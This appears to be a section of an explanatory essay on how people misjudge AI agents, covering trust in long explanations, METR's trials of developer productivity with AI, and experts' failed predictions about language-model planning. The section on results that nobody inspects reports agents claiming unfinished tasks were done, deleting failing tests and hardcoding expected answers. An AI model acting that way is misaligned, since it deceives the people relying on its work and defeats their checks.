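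People can mistake length for quality. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Agents' plans are often long. The web agent tested by Aghzal and colleagues, for instance, wrote nearly twice as many subgoals as human experts did. But the finding may not apply to plans, because Steyvers and colleagues tested answers to questions. Some participants in the study by He and colleagues disliked long plans, and one called them far too detailed. An explanation's content probably matters as well, since explanations that pointed out errors didn't make people more trusting in the study by Chen, Yang and colleagues.

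### Developers who felt faster

People also misjudge an AI system's help after using it for many hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

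Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers would think they had taken 80 minutes when they had taken 119. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

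The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks were long. But they misjudged how the AI affected those times, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that when they had AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

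Even on tasks that allowed AI, developers could choose not to use it. A developer who knew that AI would slow a task down could have worked without it, so misjudging its effect probably caused some of the delay. Similarly, someone may give an agent a project because its plan looks good, then spend longer repairing the result than they would have spent doing the job themselves.

The trial is strong evidence about perception because the researchers measured the times and assigned AI use at random. It is weaker evidence about how people judge plans, because the developers were judging their own productivity with an assistant, not an agent's chance of finishing alone, and they knew their projects unusually well. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

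The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 and collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true gain is likely larger.

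It is harder to tell whether developers still overestimate the gain. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The 18% time saving in the follow-up is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. The two figures are hard to compare because the people, tools and tasks were different, and the follow-up probably underestimates the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they had learned from the earlier trial to be more careful. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who made the most extreme claims, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

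More recent studies don't rely on self-reports, but they measure different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that the newer model helps more, but not how much either helps compared with no AI. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI assistance. Someone who cited the 2025 trial as proof that AI slows developers down today would be underestimating how much it helps them.

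### Results that nobody inspects

If people rarely check plans, they may not check the finished work either. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) argues that this lack of checking explains the many stories of agents building complex software for days without help. Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks that some of the people telling these stories believe them. The agent fails at one task, reports success and builds later work on the error, which Gorman calls "silent failing".

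A program that passes its tests can still be broken if the tests are weak. Gorman recommends *mutation testing*, in which a tool plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests detect. Suppose the tests detect 70% of planted faults, and the agent has left ten faults of the same kind in the program. The chance that the tests find all ten is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Agents can make the tests even less reliable by deleting the ones that fail or by writing code that returns the expected answers without computing them.

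Agents do sometimes fail silently. *Agents of Chaos* documents cases in which they reported tasks as finished when they weren't. But Gorman gives no figures for how often inspected projects turn out to be broken, so the essay doesn't show that silent failure explains most of the success stories.

Gorman also overstates the failures of the C compiler and the web browser that agents built in early 2026 by writing that they "didn't work". The compiler can build Linux and the browser can display real websites, but both have clear defects and it would be fair to call them unreliable. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a clearer counterexample, because both Lean and human experts checked it. Gorman's argument applies best to projects where the only evidence of success is a confident final message and tests that the agent could edit.

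The essay ends by suggesting that this kind of technology will never be reliable over long runs. Evidence that people have overlooked failures doesn't support a prediction about all future models, and similar predictions have often been wrong.

### Experts who expected too little

Several experts saw language models fail at planning between 2022 and 2024 and concluded that the failures were permanent. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argued this in an essay from around March 2024, based on an article for *The New Yorker*. Researchers had asked GPT-4 to change one number on the left of $7 \times 4 + 8 \times 8 = 92$ so that the total became 106. The answer is to replace the 4 with a 6, but GPT-4 got it wrong. It also struggled with stacking blocks and scheduling shipments. Newport argued that all these tasks require simulating the future, which people do all the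 time, and that making language models larger or training them more would never let them do "true planning".

Newport's essay argues from the structure of language models, in which information passes through the network in one direction, with no loop for trying out possibilities. This is true while the model produces a single word or word fragment. But the software then adds that output to the input and runs the network again, so the model can write down a possible move, work out the result and reject it. A reader pointed this out in the comments under the essay. Kambhampati's argument about computing time also leaves out these repeated runs.

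Language models that write out long reasoning have since done what Newport said a language model alone could never do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on formal puzzles are the clearest example. Newport did expect progress from systems that combine a language model with separate planning software, and those systems work well.

Others underestimated the speed of progress without claiming any permanent limit. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons looked much too low by March. Other forecasts were too optimistic. The economists and machine learning researchers in METR's trial expected a large speed-up, but there was a slowdown, and people who hoped in 2023 that BabyAGI would automate whole companies were disappointed. These examples can't show which error is more common because they aren't a random sample of expert forecasts.

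In both errors, people draw conclusions from too little evidence. An optimist who reads a good plan and assumes that the agent can carry it out needs a record of finished projects. A pessimist who sees a model fail a puzzle and assumes that its successors will fail too needs an argument that still holds when the model can write thousands of words before answering. Newport's failed prediction was about whether models can produce valid plans at all, so it doesn't show that readers judge agents' plans well. Similarly, people's trust in GPT-3.5-turbo's flawed plans doesn't show that later agents plan badly.

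Whether people overestimate an agent also depends on how often it succeeds. In the study by He and colleagues, participants who could not change anything trusted 87% of the plans when 54% of the tasks ended well, so they were too optimistic by 33 percentage points. The same answers about an agent that succeeded 95% of the time would be too pessimistic by eight points, even though the participants would be no better or worse at judging plans. They would still reject sound plans about as often as flawed ones, and they would still approve most of the plans that failed.
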